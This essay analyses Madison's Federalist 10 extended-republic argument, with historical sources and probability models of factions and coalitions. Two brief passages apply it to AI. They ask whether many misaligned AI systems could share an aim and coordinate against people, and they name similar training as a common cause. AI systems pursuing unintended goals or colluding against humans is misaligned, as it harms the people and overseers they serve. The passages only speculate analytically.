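# Madison's extended-republic argument: whether many factions prevent majority tyranny, and whether many AI systems would

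## What problem was Madison trying to solve?

*Federalist 10* is an essay by James Madison, a Virginia politician and later the fourth president of the United States. It appeared in a New York newspaper on 22 November 1787, in a series that Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote under the pseudonym "Publius". They wanted New York to ratify the Constitution that a convention in Philadelphia had drafted that summer. Under the existing agreement, the Articles of Confederation, thirteen nearly independent states sent delegates to a Congress that could ask for money and obedience but couldn't compel either. The new Constitution would create a national government over all the states, with powers of its own.

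Opponents objected that a country so large could not remain a free republic. Madison replied that size was an advantage. In a large republic with many interests, he argued, a majority is less likely to share an unjust aim, and less able to act on it if it does. His argument contradicted what most educated people of the time believed about republics.

### The small-republic doctrine

The French philosopher Montesquieu was the great authority against large republics. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he held that a republic naturally has a small territory and cannot otherwise last. A large republic, he wrote, contains "men of large fortunes, and consequently of less moderation", who come to think that they can rise by oppressing their fellow citizens.

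In *Beyond Publius*, the political theorist Jacob Levy finds several arguments in the doctrine. One is that a republic depends on civic virtue, the willingness of citizens to put the common good before their own. This willingness weakens in a large state, where fortunes grow unequal and private interests diverge. Another is that even a public-spirited citizen can hardly tell what is good for a country of great ports and remote mountain villages. A third is that a large state needs a large army, whose general may end up ruling it, as Caesar did in Rome and Cromwell in England. Modern readers tend to forget the argument about armies, which Publius answered in other papers. *Federalist 10* deals with interests and virtue.

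Experience seemed to support Montesquieu's doctrine. The historian Rachel Hammersley, in *Myths Concerning Republicanism 5*, calls it an eighteenth-century commonplace and notes that readers explained away the exceptions on the grounds that the Dutch and Swiss republics were leagues of smaller ones and the English republic of the mid-seventeenth century had been brief and precarious. Montesquieu himself recommended such leagues, which he called confederate republics. Their members join forces for defence, but each still governs itself.

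On 18 October 1787, five weeks before Madison's essay, a New York newspaper printed a restatement of the doctrine as an argument against the Constitution. The writer, who signed himself "Brutus", was an Anti-Federalist, as the Constitution's opponents were usually called. Scholars still dispute his identity; the introduction to *Essays of Brutus I through XVI* lists Robert Yates and Melancton Smith of New York among the candidates. In *Brutus, no. 1*, he quoted Montesquieu and then made his own argument. In a republic, he wrote, "the manners, sentiments, and interests of the people should be similar". Otherwise each part's representatives would constantly oppose the rest, and public business would stall. The United States had nearly three million people, with different climates, products, habits and laws. A legislature large enough to know what they all wanted would be too unwieldy to act,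 and a smaller one would not know. Citizens who knew little of their distant rulers would not trust them or support their laws, so the government would have to use soldiers to enforce them.

Brutus added that the people of Georgia and New Hampshire, not knowing one another's minds, "could not act in concert" to remove bad representatives. Madison would soon rely on almost the same idea, that distance keeps people from combining. Brutus was thinking of citizens who need to unite against their rulers, and Madison of a majority that might unite against a minority, so both could be right.

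Brutus's appeal to history is weaker than his reasoning about representation. He pointed out that no free republic had ever approached the size of the United States, but that shows only that nobody had tried. The Greek and Roman republics he cited lost their freedom after conquering large territories, whereas the American states were joining by consent. Hamilton's reply in *Federalist No. 9* was sharper. He observed that almost every American state was already larger than the republics Montesquieu had in mind, so the doctrine, taken strictly, ruled out the states as well as the union. But as Levy points out, this also meant that the states were too large to be members of Montesquieu's confederate republic, which was made up of small, virtuous republics. Publius therefore could not really borrow Montesquieu's authority for the union and needed a new argument for it.

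### What Madison saw in the states

The historian Jack Rakove's *Factionalism Yesterday, Polarization Today* (The Dispatch, 2025) describes Madison as the most influential member of Virginia's lower house in the mid-1780s, where he saw factional lawmaking at first hand. In April 1787, a few weeks before the Philadelphia convention, Madison wrote *Vices of the Political System of the United States*, which lists eleven defects. Most concern how the states treated Congress and one another. They ignored requests for money, broke treaties and restricted each other's trade. The last three concern the laws each state made for its own people, which Madison found too numerous, too changeable and often unjust.

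Debt was the most contentious subject, and several kinds of state law helped debtors at their creditors' expense. A state could issue paper money, and if the notes lost value, a debtor could repay a loan with money worth less than he had borrowed. A state could also let debtors pay by instalments, close the courts to debt suits, or make creditors accept property instead of money. Madison considered these laws aggressions against other states too, because creditors often lived in a different state from their debtors. Legislatures also changed laws quickly, repealing them before anyone could judge their merits and sometimes before more remote districts had heard of them. These changes could catch traders, including foreign ones, unprepared. Madison estimated that the laws passed in the few years since independence filled as many pages as those of the century before.

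This account is Madison's alone, and he was not neutral. He already wanted a stronger national government, and as Rakove says, anyone who was both a nationalist and a republican in 1787 had to explain why a national republic would be better than the small ones it would overrule. The memorandum contains no figures for what creditors lost, and a farmer in debt would presumably have described the same laws as relief. Still, Madison's argument requires only that a majority in a state could pass an unjust law and that nothing within the state would reliably stop it, not that all of these laws were unjust.

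Madison blamed unjust laws partly on bad rulers. He thought that ambition and personal interest brought more men into office than public spirit did, that such men presented selfish measures as public ones, and that honest but unenlightened colleagues followed them. He doubted that the next election would always correct this. But he found a "still more fatal" cause among the people themselves. Every civilised society contains creditors and debtors, rich and poor, farmers, merchants and manufacturers, rival sects and the followers of rival leaders. Under majority rule, whichever combination of these groups forms the majority makes the law, and replacing the representatives does not help when the voters themselves want an unjust measure.

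Madison then considered what might restrain such a majority. Prudence should, since honesty serves its interests in the long run, but nations forget this as easily as individuals do. Concern for reputation weakens as more people share the blame, and the opinion that matters within a society is the majority's own. He remarked that no assemblyman in Rhode Island had ever considered how paper money would look in France, or even in Massachusetts. He could not rely on religion either, because assembly members who have sworn an oath will join in acts that each would refuse alone, and religious zeal can itself become a motive for oppression.

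Madison illustrated the problem with three people, each of whose interests depends on the votes of the others. If two of them have an interest opposed to the rights of the third, nobody would think the third person safe. He saw no reason to think a thousand people would be any safer against two thousand.

Madison described two separate conditions of majority oppression: a common motive, meaning that enough people want the same unjust thing at the same time, and concert, meaning that they can find one another, trust one another and act together. He argued that a large society makes a common motive less likely and concert harder. But he was explicit that once a majority shares an interest or passion, it is no weaker in a large society than in a small one, so larger numbers do not protect anyone by themselves. Size might affect one condition a good deal and the other hardly at all.

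Madison concluded that the evils of popular government are worse in small states than in large ones. He noted that this contradicted the "prevailing Theory". In *Vices of the Political System of the United States by James Madison*, the historian Kevin Gutzman (2013) explains that Madison meant Montesquieu's theory.

Madison also conceded in the memorandum that the majority does not always hold power, although republican theory treats right and power as the same thing because it places both in the majority. He wrote that a third of the people may conquer the other two thirds if that third has the military skill and the money, and that the theory is even less accurate where slavery exists. His remedy for majority tyranny therefore assumes a society in which votes decide who prevails.

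### What Madison may have taken from Hume

The Scottish philosopher David Hume had reversed the doctrine before Madison did. His *Idea of a Perfect Commonwealth* (1752) plans a model republic on the scale of Great Britain, divided into 100 counties of 100 parishes each. Every parish elects one representative, and the hundred representatives of each county choose ten magistrates and a senator from among themselves. The 10,000 representatives hold the legislative power, but they meet and vote by county, never as one body. Hume thought that in a single large assembly an absurd idea spreads from neighbour to neighbour until everyone holds it, and that good sense has a better chance when people deliberate in separate groups.

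At the end of the essay he rejected the common opinion that only a city or a small territory can be a republic. He thought a large republic was harder to set up but easier to keep steady. In a city, people live so close together that popular passions spread through all of them. In a large country, the parts are so far apart that intrigue, prejudice or passion can hardly rush them into measures against the public interest.

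Hume's argument clearly resembles Madison's, but more on how a large state keeps a majority from acting together than on how it keeps one from sharing a motive. Levy credits Hume with the idea that the many interests of a large state might balance one another. In the passage that most resembles Madison, though, Hume relies on distance and on elections held in stages. Madison puts much more emphasis on the idea that a larger territory takes in more interests, so that a majority seldom shares a motive at all. Hume also admitted that the distant parts of a large state do not easily combine in a plan of free government, but "easily conspire" in reverence for a single person, who may use that favour to seize power. This is a problem for Madison's argument too, because people who never confer can still support the same leader.

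How much Madison borrowed from Hume is uncertain. *Beyond Hume* (Zubia 2026) reports that most scholars have treated the debt as indisputable since a 1957 essay by the historian Douglass Adair. The evidence is the resemblance between the two men's arguments and the inclusion of Hume's essays on the extracurricular reading list of John Witherspoon, Madison's teacher at Princeton. The popular picture of Madison writing *Federalist 10* with Hume open on his desk has no foundation. Zubia accepts that Madison probably learned something from Hume about the uses of faction, but argues that he considered the clash of interests less important than government by disinterested representatives who reason about the common good. Madison later mocked the idea of creating more parties to have more checks, comparing it to promoting new vices because they might counteract the old ones. On this reading, he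 valued the variety of interests that already existed but did not recommend creating more.

### The terms of *Federalist 10*

Rakove explains that in ordinary eighteenth-century usage, a faction was a group of legislators gathered round a leader or an issue. In *Federalist 10*, Madison applied the word to citizens. He defined a faction as any number of them, whether a majority or a minority, who act together from a common passion or interest "adverse to the rights of other citizens" or to the lasting interests of the whole community. They need not be organised, but calling them a faction involves a moral judgement. Debtors who vote for relief form a faction only if the relief violates someone's rights or damages the community, so two people might agree on every fact about a vote and still disagree about whether a faction had won it.

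A minority faction can obstruct the government and disturb the peace, but Madison thought the majority could ultimately defeat it by voting, which he called the republican principle. The problem he set out to solve was majority faction, which can use the same principle to oppress the rest lawfully.

Madison used "pure democracy" to mean a small society whose citizens assemble and run the government in person. He used "republic" to mean a government by elected representatives, which most people today would call a democracy. An extended republic is a representative government over a large territory and population, and therefore over many interests. Levy recounts that Thomas Paine later maintained that the whole small-republic doctrine came from confusing republics with direct democracies. That may answer some versions of the doctrine, but not the one Madison faced in New York, because Brutus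 also defined a free republic as one in which the people consent to laws through representatives, and he still thought the United States was too large for one.

Few commentators singled the essay out before 1913. *The Tenth Federalist Revisited* (Adair, 2017) recounts how the historian Charles Beard made it famous that year. He read it as a defence of property and of the creditors who wanted a national government able to repay the public debt. Later historians, including Rakove, have mostly read it as a defence of republican government against its critics, with paper money as one worry among several.

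Artificial intelligence now raises a version of Madison's problem. A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If there are many AI systems, with different makers and tasks, and some are misaligned, their number might protect people as Madison thought the number of interests would protect citizens. On this reasoning, misaligned systems would pursue different ends, so they would seldom share a harmful aim, and those that did would have trouble finding each other and acting together. But his example of the three voters applies here too, because a thousand systems offer no more safety than three if most of them have the same reason to act against people and can do so together.

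## How does the argument of Federalist 10 work, step by step?

In *The Federalist 10*, Madison considered the possible cures for faction, rejected those he thought impossible or worse than faction itself, and settled on a large republic.

### Why a free society always has factions

A government can either remove the causes of faction or control its effects. Madison saw two ways to remove the causes. The first was to abolish liberty, which he thought as foolish as abolishing air because it feeds fire. The second was to give all citizens the same opinions, passions and interests, which he thought impossible. People reason imperfectly, so while they are free they will reach different conclusions, and self-love will attach their passions to those conclusions. They also differ in their ability to acquire property. Madison called protecting these abilities the first object of government, but doing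 so helps produce the divisions that a free government has to manage, because citizens will own different amounts and kinds of property and want different laws.

Madison considered unequal property the most common and durable source of faction, but he also listed religion, theories of government and loyalty to rival leaders. When people had nothing serious to quarrel about, he argued, trivial distinctions had been enough to set them against each other.

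Madison had tried out much of the same reasoning four weeks before the essay appeared, in a private letter to Thomas Jefferson dated 24 October 1787. Those who favour small republics, he wrote, imagine citizens with the same interests and feelings in every respect. If such citizens existed, the case for small republics would be conclusive. Whatever served the majority would also serve the minority, the two could differ only in their opinions about the common good, and a small territory would make those opinions easy to collect. Madison thus accepted much of what Brutus had said about the advantages of similar citizens. But he denied that any civilised society had such citizens, and even a state as small as Rhode Island had creditors and debtors.

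These divisions are dangerous because lawmakers have a stake in the laws they make. Madison observed that nobody may judge his own case, yet legislators constantly do something close to it. When an assembly considers a law on private debts, the creditors are one party and the debtors the other, and the larger party decides. Landowners and manufacturers would settle a tariff on foreign goods differently, and probably neither would consider justice alone. Taxation offers the greatest temptation, because the majority saves every shilling it shifts onto the minority. Madison did not expect wise leaders to solve the problem, because they would not always be in office, and even when they were, distant considerations would seldom outweigh an immediate interest.

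### Why he did not trust majorities to restrain themselves

Madison concluded that the causes of faction could not be removed, so he turned to controlling its effects. Under the republican principle, the majority can outvote a minority faction, which meant he needed a remedy only for majority factions.

In the letter to Jefferson, Madison doubted that a majority would restrain itself. He repeated his example of two people against a third and scaled it up to two hundred thousand against one hundred thousand. He also judged prudence, concern for reputation and religion more harshly as restraints than he had in April. He wrote that majorities not only forget that honesty is the best policy but often reverse the maxim, treating whatever is politic as honest. Religion, he added, had been a motive for oppression much more often than a restraint, even in its calmest state.

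Madison used historical evidence. In *Wednesday, June 6*, the record of that day's debate at the Philadelphia convention, he told the delegates that rich and poor in Greece and Rome had oppressed each other by turns, and that in America debtors had defrauded creditors and landowners had burdened merchants. He added that "the mere distinction of color" had been the basis for the most oppressive dominion people had ever exercised over one another. These cases show that groups with power sometimes abuse it, which is enough for his purpose, but they can't show how often prudence or conscience restrains a majority, because a majority that holds back leaves no unjust law to cite.

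### What a larger society changes

Madison reasoned that if a majority won't restrain itself, the only protection is to prevent its members either from sharing a motive to oppress others or from acting together on it. Preventing one would be enough, and he thought a large republic made both less likely.

Madison argues that a smaller society probably contains fewer distinct parties and interests, and that the fewer there are, the more often a single one will include a majority. Extending the republic brings in more of them, so a majority is less likely to share a motive to violate other people's rights. His examples are crazes for paper money, an abolition of debts or an equal division of property, any of which might take over one state more easily than the whole union. The argument depends on the new territory containing different interests; adding a second farming district full of debtors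 to the first, for example, would increase the population without adding an interest. Madison did not try to calculate how much each additional interest reduces the probability of such a majority, or on what assumptions.

At the convention, Madison applied the test to the small-state delegates' fear that Virginia, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania would combine against them. He replied, in *Thursday, June 28*, that such a combination needed some interest that the three shared and the others did not, and he could find none. The three lay far apart and were no more alike in manners or religion than other states. Massachusetts's staple was fish, Pennsylvania's was flour and Virginia's was tobacco. The journals of Congress did not show them voting together. Their size did not give them a common interest either, and history suggested that large states became rivals, as Carthage and Rome had, and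 later France and Austria. Madison thought that Americans perhaps owed their liberty to the enmity between England and France.

This is a stronger argument than counting parties, because it depends on what the supposed conspirators would gain by combining. But Madison's examples also show that keeping strong parties from combining does not always protect weak ones. He said that quarrels among Sparta, Athens and Thebes, rather than any alliance among them, had ruined the smaller members of their league. This helped his case at the convention, where he wanted the small states to accept a strong national government over the large ones.

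The argument about coordination applies when enough people do share a motive. In a large country, Madison wrote, it will be harder for them "to discover their own strength, and to act in unison with each other". Suppose that six citizens in ten want to cancel all debts. In a town that governs itself by assembly, they would learn from a show of hands that they have a majority, and might pass the law the same afternoon. If they live in thirteen states connected by bad roads, each knows little about opinion outside the neighbourhood. They may not realise that they could win, and if they do, they still have to agree on a measure and on candidates who will support it.

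A majority can coordinate more easily to vote than to rebel. Madison told the Constitutional Convention that in a republic a united majority always has the opportunity to oppress. Its members don't need to march or keep a secret, and may only need to recognise the same candidate as theirs.

Madison added a third effect. When people know their purpose is unjust or dishonourable, distrust limits communication among them in proportion to the number whose agreement they need. Someone planning a fraud with two friends may speak freely, but someone who needs two thousand accomplices has to approach strangers who might refuse and expose the plan. This effect doesn't depend on distance, so even people in the same city would face it.

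Distrust is also the only one of the three effects that depends on the conspirators' conscience. The political scientist George Carey (1995), in *Madison's Theory of the Republic*, points out that it presupposes accepted standards of what is unjust, and factious leaders who sense that they are breaking them. He doubts how much it would restrain factions of the kind Madison describes. Madison's claim earlier in the essay that self-love shapes opinion strengthens this doubt. If he is right, debtors who want to cancel their debts will usually believe they deserve relief, so they will campaign for it openly and distrust will hardly slow them down.

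### Why would size stop only unjust majorities?

Madison wanted a government that could act. In *Federalist 51*, he claimed that a majority coalition in the extended republic could seldom form except on principles of justice and the general good. But a wide variety of interests and a large territory would seem to hinder every majority, including one that wants to build a useful canal. Carey considers this an obvious difficulty in the theory, and *Federalist 10* doesn't address it directly.

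Carey's answer starts from Madison's remark about people who judge their own case. He argues that on most questions only a small part of a large population has a stake, and the rest can act somewhat like a jury. The competing groups have to persuade these people, who gain nothing from an unjust law and so are likely to apply the community's ordinary standards. In a small republic almost everyone has taken a side, so there is no jury to persuade. This would explain why a large republic obstructs unjust measures more than just ones.

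This reconstruction is good, though Madison never states it, and it works only while the jurors remain disinterested. Carey accepts this condition and concludes that the theory presupposes a fairly passive government. A government that distributes benefits widely gives nearly everyone a stake, and groups then trade support to assemble a majority. Carey was a critic of the American welfare state, and readers who don't share his politics may resist his conclusion. The point about trading support doesn't depend on that conclusion, because a citizen with no direct interest in a law may still vote for it in return for something else.

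Madison's earlier writing gives a further reason for doubt. In April, he had complained that the states failed to act together even where all would gain, such as on trade, naturalisation and canals. He also observed that the states might all disobey Congress, even if all were inclined to obey, because each doubted that the others would. Distrust can evidently defeat honest purposes as well as dishonest ones. A national government that could enforce its laws would solve the problem of compliance once a law existed, but it would not help a well-meaning majority to form.

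### Better representatives are a separate argument

*Federalist 10* also contains an argument about who governs. A republic hands decisions to a few elected representatives, and Madison hoped that they would "refine and enlarge the public views" by seeing further than their constituents and caring more about justice. But he admitted that men with local prejudices or sinister designs might win office by intrigue or corruption and then betray the people. So he had to show that large republics choose better representatives than small ones, and he gave two reasons.

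Madison gave two reasons why a large republic is more likely to elect good representatives. The first is that it has more fit candidates for each seat. Every assembly needs enough members to prevent a few from plotting together, but not so many that it becomes a crowd, so the number of seats grows more slowly than the population. Suppose one person in a hundred is fit for office. A republic of 10,000 people with 50 seats has 100 fit people, or two for each seat, while a republic of one million with 200 seats has 10,000, or fifty for each seat. The second reason is that a candidate who needs more votes will find it harder to win them by bribery and similar tricks.

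The arithmetic is sound, but it concerns only the range of candidates available to voters. Carey compares voters to the football coach of a large school, who has more talent to select from than the coach of a small one but may still select badly. At the convention on 6 June, General Pinckney of South Carolina said that most people in his state wanted paper money as legal tender and that the legislature, out of some sense of character, had refused it. George Mason of Virginia said that state legislatures had issued paper money when the people were against it. Pinckney's example fits Madison's hope about representatives and Mason's fits his fear, but neither involves the size of the electorate.

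Madison also thought the benefits of size had a limit. A representative with too many voters will know little of their local circumstances, while one with too few will be too attached to those circumstances to pursue national goals. Madison believed the Constitution struck a balance by leaving local matters to the states.

The argument about representatives and the one about many interests could each fail without damaging the other. Madison distinguished them himself. Near the end of the essay, he asks whether the advantage of a large republic lies in its representatives, its variety of parties, or the obstacles it creates to a majority acting together. In his April memorandum, he had called the selection of good representatives an "auxiliary" aim.

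Representation complicates the argument that distance makes it harder for a majority to act in concert. Madison objected to pure democracy partly because citizens who meet in one place can easily communicate and combine. Members of a national legislature also meet in one place, so the protection has to come mostly from the different interests of the people who elected them.

### The comparison with religious sects

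Madison's favourite illustration was religion. In *The Federalist 51* (February 1788), he wrote that a free government must secure civil rights in the same way as religious ones. Many sects protect religious freedom, many interests protect civil rights, and the degree of security depends on how many there are. He presumed that this number depends on the size of the country and its population. Hamilton also claimed to have written the essay, but its modern editors think the internal evidence favours Madison.

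Madison expanded on the comparison with religious sects in a speech to the Virginia ratifying convention on 12 June 1788, answering a complaint that the Constitution had no bill of rights to protect religion. He replied that a bill of rights would be poor protection if one sect formed a majority. He argued that religious freedom in America came from its many sects, none of which could outnumber the rest. A single state might agree on some religious project, he said, but the United States contained too many sects for that.

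The example of religious sects is attractive because sects that each want exclusive public support are natural rivals, but it may be too favourable. Most citizens belong to one sect at most, whereas the same person can be a farmer, a debtor and a Virginian, so economic interests overlap and can merge in ways that rival churches cannot. Sects can also cooperate if they care more about suppressing some other belief than about their own differences. Madison also said in the same speech that a majority of Virginians firmly opposed giving any sect an exclusive establishment. Perhaps they held that view because there were so many sects, but both their opinion and the number of sects were protecting dissenters.

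Two days earlier, Edmund Randolph, the governor of Virginia, had told the same convention that he was glad of a variety of sects because they "keep one another in order". He expected an attack on religious liberty by Congress to raise alarm throughout America, and he thought even a wicked Congress would not risk the resentment of most of the country's sects. Madison's argument relies on sects failing to unite to attack others, while Randolph's relies on them uniting to resist an attack, which requires each sect to see a threat to another as a threat to itself.

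*Federalist 51* also explains why Madison preferred having many factions to creating an independent power to protect minorities. Such a power, a hereditary monarch for example, might adopt the majority's unjust aims or turn against everyone. Madison predicted that if Rhode Island stood alone, its factions would govern so badly that they would soon call for such a power themselves. A republic divided into many groups could protect minorities while the people kept all authority.

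### How large is too large?

In the letter to Jefferson, Madison summed up his policy as *divide et impera*, "divide and rule". This was the notorious maxim of tyrants, but he thought it was, with certain qualifications, the only way to administer a republic justly. He wanted divisions to keep people from oppressing each other, but the same divisions could also keep them from resisting a tyrant, which is why tyrants divide people.

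Madison told Jefferson that the doctrine holds only "within a sphere of a mean extent", meaning in a republic of middle size. If the republic is too small, a majority can too easily combine against the weaker party. If it is too large, "a defensive concert may be rendered too difficult", meaning that people may struggle to unite against rulers who oppress them all. Madison wanted a government neutral enough to stop one part of society from invading the rights of another, and dependent enough on society not to betray the whole. He thought that absolute monarchs tended to meet only the first requirement and small republics only the second.

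*Federalist 10* omits this middle-size condition, and its only limit on size concerns how well representatives know their electors. Madison restored the condition briefly in *Federalist 51*, writing that a larger society is more capable of self-government "provided it lie within a practicable sphere". He added that federalism could make that sphere very large, but he never said how to recognise the right size. At the convention, he inferred that wherever faction and oppression prevailed, the state was too small. If that were the only test, no failure could count against the theory, because any oppression of a minority would be taken as proof that the republic needed enlarging.

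After the new government began, Madison worried more about the upper limit on a republic's size. In an essay of 3 December 1791, which Teaching American History reprints from the *National Gazette*, he imagined a union without state governments. He argued that ten or twenty million people spread over so large a territory could not combine their voices without these "local organs". Partial protests would have no effect, people would fall silent, and the government would act as it chose. In his theory, the states therefore kept local questions local and gave citizens an existing organisation through which to resist the central government.

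He also hoped in that essay that the interests and affections of the states would grow closer, because citizens who trusted one another would become alarmed sooner and defend their liberty more effectively. This is hard to reconcile with his praise of variety in 1787. He may have wanted people to drop mistaken rivalries, not to have the same occupations and property. Even so, he now saw a danger in disunity, which he had earlier treated as a safeguard.

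Sixteen days later, in *Public Opinion* in the *National Gazette*, Madison argued that in a larger country the public's real opinion is harder to find out and easier to counterfeit, and each individual feels less significant. Good roads, domestic trade, newspapers and representatives who travel back and forth help people exchange views, which he called "equivalent to a contraction of territorial limits". Distance, then, matters mainly because it slows communication. Madison welcomed better communication where a country was too large for liberty. But newspapers that let citizens learn that others share their alarm can also let an unjust majority learn how strong it is.

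*James Madison's Psychology of Public Opinion* (2009), an article in *Political Research Quarterly*, connects these essays with the "practicable sphere", which it interprets as a middle size at which an enlightened majority can form and mobilise against an abusive government. On this interpretation, Madison wanted some majorities to be able to act together, and his design depends on size hindering oppressors more than their victims. His remark about distrust suggests one reason it might: people defending their rights can say openly what they want. This openness helps much less when the victims are a small group that nobody else expects to belong to.

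In his letter to Jefferson, Madison gave this account of large republics while defending a national veto over state laws, which the convention had narrowly rejected. He thought the veto necessary because states could commit injustice in endless ways, and the Constitution's bans on paper money and on violating contracts would stop only some of them. The Constitution he defended in *Federalist 10* lacked this veto, so even if a large republic does protect minorities from a national majority, as he argued, a majority within a single state could still use all the powers the states had kept.

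### The premises

Madison stated some of the argument's premises outright and took others for granted. It needs all five of these:

1. **Interests differ.** People in a large society want different things, and enlarging it brings in new interests instead of more people with the old ones.
2. **None holds a majority.** No single interest includes more than half of those who decide, and separate interests seldom share an unjust aim. A society divided mainly by one line, such as colour, can fail this condition at any size.
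3. **Concert gets harder with numbers.** The more people a scheme needs, the more trouble they have in discovering their strength, trusting one another and acting together. This depends on how well they can communicate.
4. **Power is counted by votes.** A minority faction is harmless in the end only if the majority can outvote it and the result holds. Besides the armed minority he had described in April, Madison thought that a third of the voters might gain the upper hand by recruiting people too poor to vote.
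5. **Those at risk can unite in defence.** The people whom a faction or a government threatens must be able to recognise the danger and combine against it, even though the size of the republic makes combining difficult.

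## When does adding more interests lower the risk?

A small model can illustrate how much adding interests lowers the risk of an unjust majority, and under what assumptions. Its numbers don't describe any real society.

### Independent groups

Suppose a society has an odd number of equal groups with one vote each, and someone proposes an unjust project, such as cancelling all debts. Each group joins with probability *p*, regardless of what the others do. The project succeeds if more than half the groups join.

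Let *p* be 0.4. With three groups, the chance that all three join is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. The chance that a particular pair joins while the third group refuses is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 9.6%. There are three possible pairs, so the chance that exactly two groups join is 28.8%. The project therefore succeeds about 35% of the time. The same calculation gives about 25% for eleven groups and 2% for 101. With 101 groups, the project needs 51 to join, but the number that join is usually about 40 and rarely reaches 51 by chance.

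In this case Madison is right, and the effect is large. But if *p* is 0.6, the risk rises with the number of groups, from 65% for three to 75% for eleven and 98% for 101. If *p* is exactly 0.5, the number of groups makes no difference. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, used the same arithmetic in his jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority of them becomes more reliable as their number grows, until it is almost certainly right. The theorem is usually used to argue for trusting large electorates, but it also implies that if each voter is more likely than not to join an unjust project, a large electorate will almost certainly do wrong.

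Adding groups makes the result depend less on luck and more on what a typical group is inclined to do. Madison's argument needs the unstated premise that most interests in the union, taken singly, would probably refuse the project. Whether they would refuse depends on the project. Creditors, merchants and anyone who hopes to borrow later have reason to oppose cancelling debts. But a special tax on one small, unpopular group saves everyone else money, so *p* could easily exceed one half in every group except the victims. In that case, dividing the rest of society more finely makes the tax more certain.

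The model also assumes that the groups are equal in size. Suppose instead that one group has 40 votes out of 100, sixty small groups have one vote each, and *p* is 0.4 for all of them. Even with 61 groups, the risk is about 40%, as high as if the large group decided alone. If the large group joins, the project needs only 11 of the small groups and nearly always gets them. If it refuses, the project needs 51 and practically never gets them. The number of interests can therefore be a poor guide to the risk when one is much larger than the rest, even if it is well short of a majority.

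Even when each unjust project is unlikely to succeed, the risk adds up over many projects. If fifty come up over the years, each with an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

### A shared cause

The most important assumption is that the groups act independently. Groups with different interests may still react to the same event, such as a war, a fall in farm prices that hurts debtors everywhere, or the rise of a leader revered even in distant parts of the country, as Hume feared. For AI systems, the shared cause could be similar training.

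Suppose such an event happens with probability 0.2 and raises every group's *p* to 0.9. Otherwise, *p* is 0.275, so the average is still 0.4 (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.275). The groups still decide separately, but the same event affects them all. The table shows the chance that the project wins a majority.

| Number of groups | Independent, *p* = 0.4 | Independent, *p* = 0.6 | Shared cause, average *p* = 0.4 |
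|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 65% | 34% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% | 24% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% | 20% |

With three or eleven groups, the shared cause makes almost no difference to the risk. With 101 groups, it makes the risk about ten times as high, and adding even more groups hardly lowers it. More groups prevent majorities from forming by chance in ordinary times, but the event happens 20% of the time, and nearly every group joins when it does.

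An observer could easily miss the effect of a shared cause, because each group joins 40% of the time with or without one, and any two groups join together 22% of the time instead of 16%. Someone who had studied only small societies would see the risk fall from 34% to 24% as the number of groups rose from three to eleven, as Madison's theory predicts. They would have no sign from those figures that the risk was about to stop falling.

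In a society with very many groups, the remaining risk is the probability that circumstances push the typical group's *p* above one half. If a shared cause raised *p* only to 0.45, there would be almost no risk, because most groups would still refuse.

Researchers on the jury theorem have reached a similar conclusion about correct decisions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) point out that real voters violate the independence premise, and they prove a replacement theorem in which large groups are fallible but do better than small ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible, even as an approximation. By analogy, a Madisonian can still say that more interests are better than fewer, but can't promise that enough of them will make the risk negligible.

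*Federalist 10* hints at a shared cause of the states' unjust laws. Madison wrote that people were expressing alarm for private rights "from one end of the continent to the other", and he blamed the factious spirit in American public administration. But if majorities in many states were making unjust laws at about the same time, something may have been affecting all of them, and it could have affected a national majority too. Madison might have replied that the unjust laws differed from state to state, so their supporters would not have agreed on a single national measure.

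The model covers only the first of Madison's two conditions, the common motive. It assumes that a majority that wants the project can carry it out. If such a majority could act together only half the time, the remaining risk of 20% would fall to 10%. Obstacles to acting together can therefore still protect people when adding more interests cannot. But the event that gives people a common motive may also make it easier for them to act together. A popular leader, for example, gives scattered supporters both an aim and someone to rally around, so Madison's two protections might fail at the same time.

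### Majorities made by bargaining

A majority can also form without a common motive, because groups can make a deal. Suppose three groups must divide 100 units by majority vote, and each wants as much as it can get. No two of them have any special reason to combine against the third, but any two can outvote the third and split everything between themselves.

Suppose A and B agree that A gets 60 and B gets 40. C, which has nothing, offers B 60 and keeps 40, and B accepts because 60 is more than 40. A now has nothing, so it offers C 60 and keeps 40. B, now excluded, then offers A 60 and keeps 40, which restores the original split.

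This is called a majority cycle in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. In this game, two groups can outvote any division, because at least one group always has something the other two can take and share. Even an equal division loses to one that gives A and B 50 each.

Madison's reasoning does not cover this case. In his example, two of the three people already share an interest against the third. Here no pair shares such an interest until it makes a bargain, so there is no common motive for a variety of interests to prevent.

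Greater variety may even make bargaining easier. Sean Ingham (2013) explains in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* that when a decision involves several issues, people can give way on those they care less about in return for gains on those they care more about. More issues allow more of these trades, which makes it easier to assemble a majority against whatever policy is in place. Adding interests may therefore reduce the number of majorities that already exist but increase the number that politicians could negotiate. Distance would do little to prevent this, because the representatives who bargain meet in one place.

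Bargaining can also pass measures that a majority opposes. Suppose a fishing region wants a subsidy for fish, an ironworking region wants a tariff on foreign iron, and a farming region wants neither. The fishing and ironworking regions dislike each other's measures, so each measure would lose two to one on its own. But if those two regions each care more about passing their own measure than about stopping the other's, both will prefer passing the two together to passing neither.

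In *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (1992), the political scientist Nicholas Miller analyses this kind of alliance, which the economist Anthony Downs had named a "coalition of minorities". Its members must be in the minority on different questions, they must care more about those questions than about the ones on which they agree with the majority, and together they must outnumber everyone else. A subsidy for fish may be wasteful without violating anyone's rights, but such a coalition could also pass measures that do. The republican principle does not prevent this, because each minority faction gets what it wants by a lawful majority vote.

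### Cross-cutting divisions

The same instability might protect people, because bargaining can break up a coalition as well as form one. Miller (1983) defended democracy on this ground in *Pluralism and Social Choice*. Pluralists, who hold that power in a democracy is spread among many competing groups, had argued that certain patterns of political preference keep a democracy stable. Social choice theorists had found that essentially the same patterns make majority decisions unstable, and regarded this as a defect. Miller suggested that unstable decisions may help keep the political system stable. A losing group has a reason to keep taking part peacefully if the coalition that beat it may not last.

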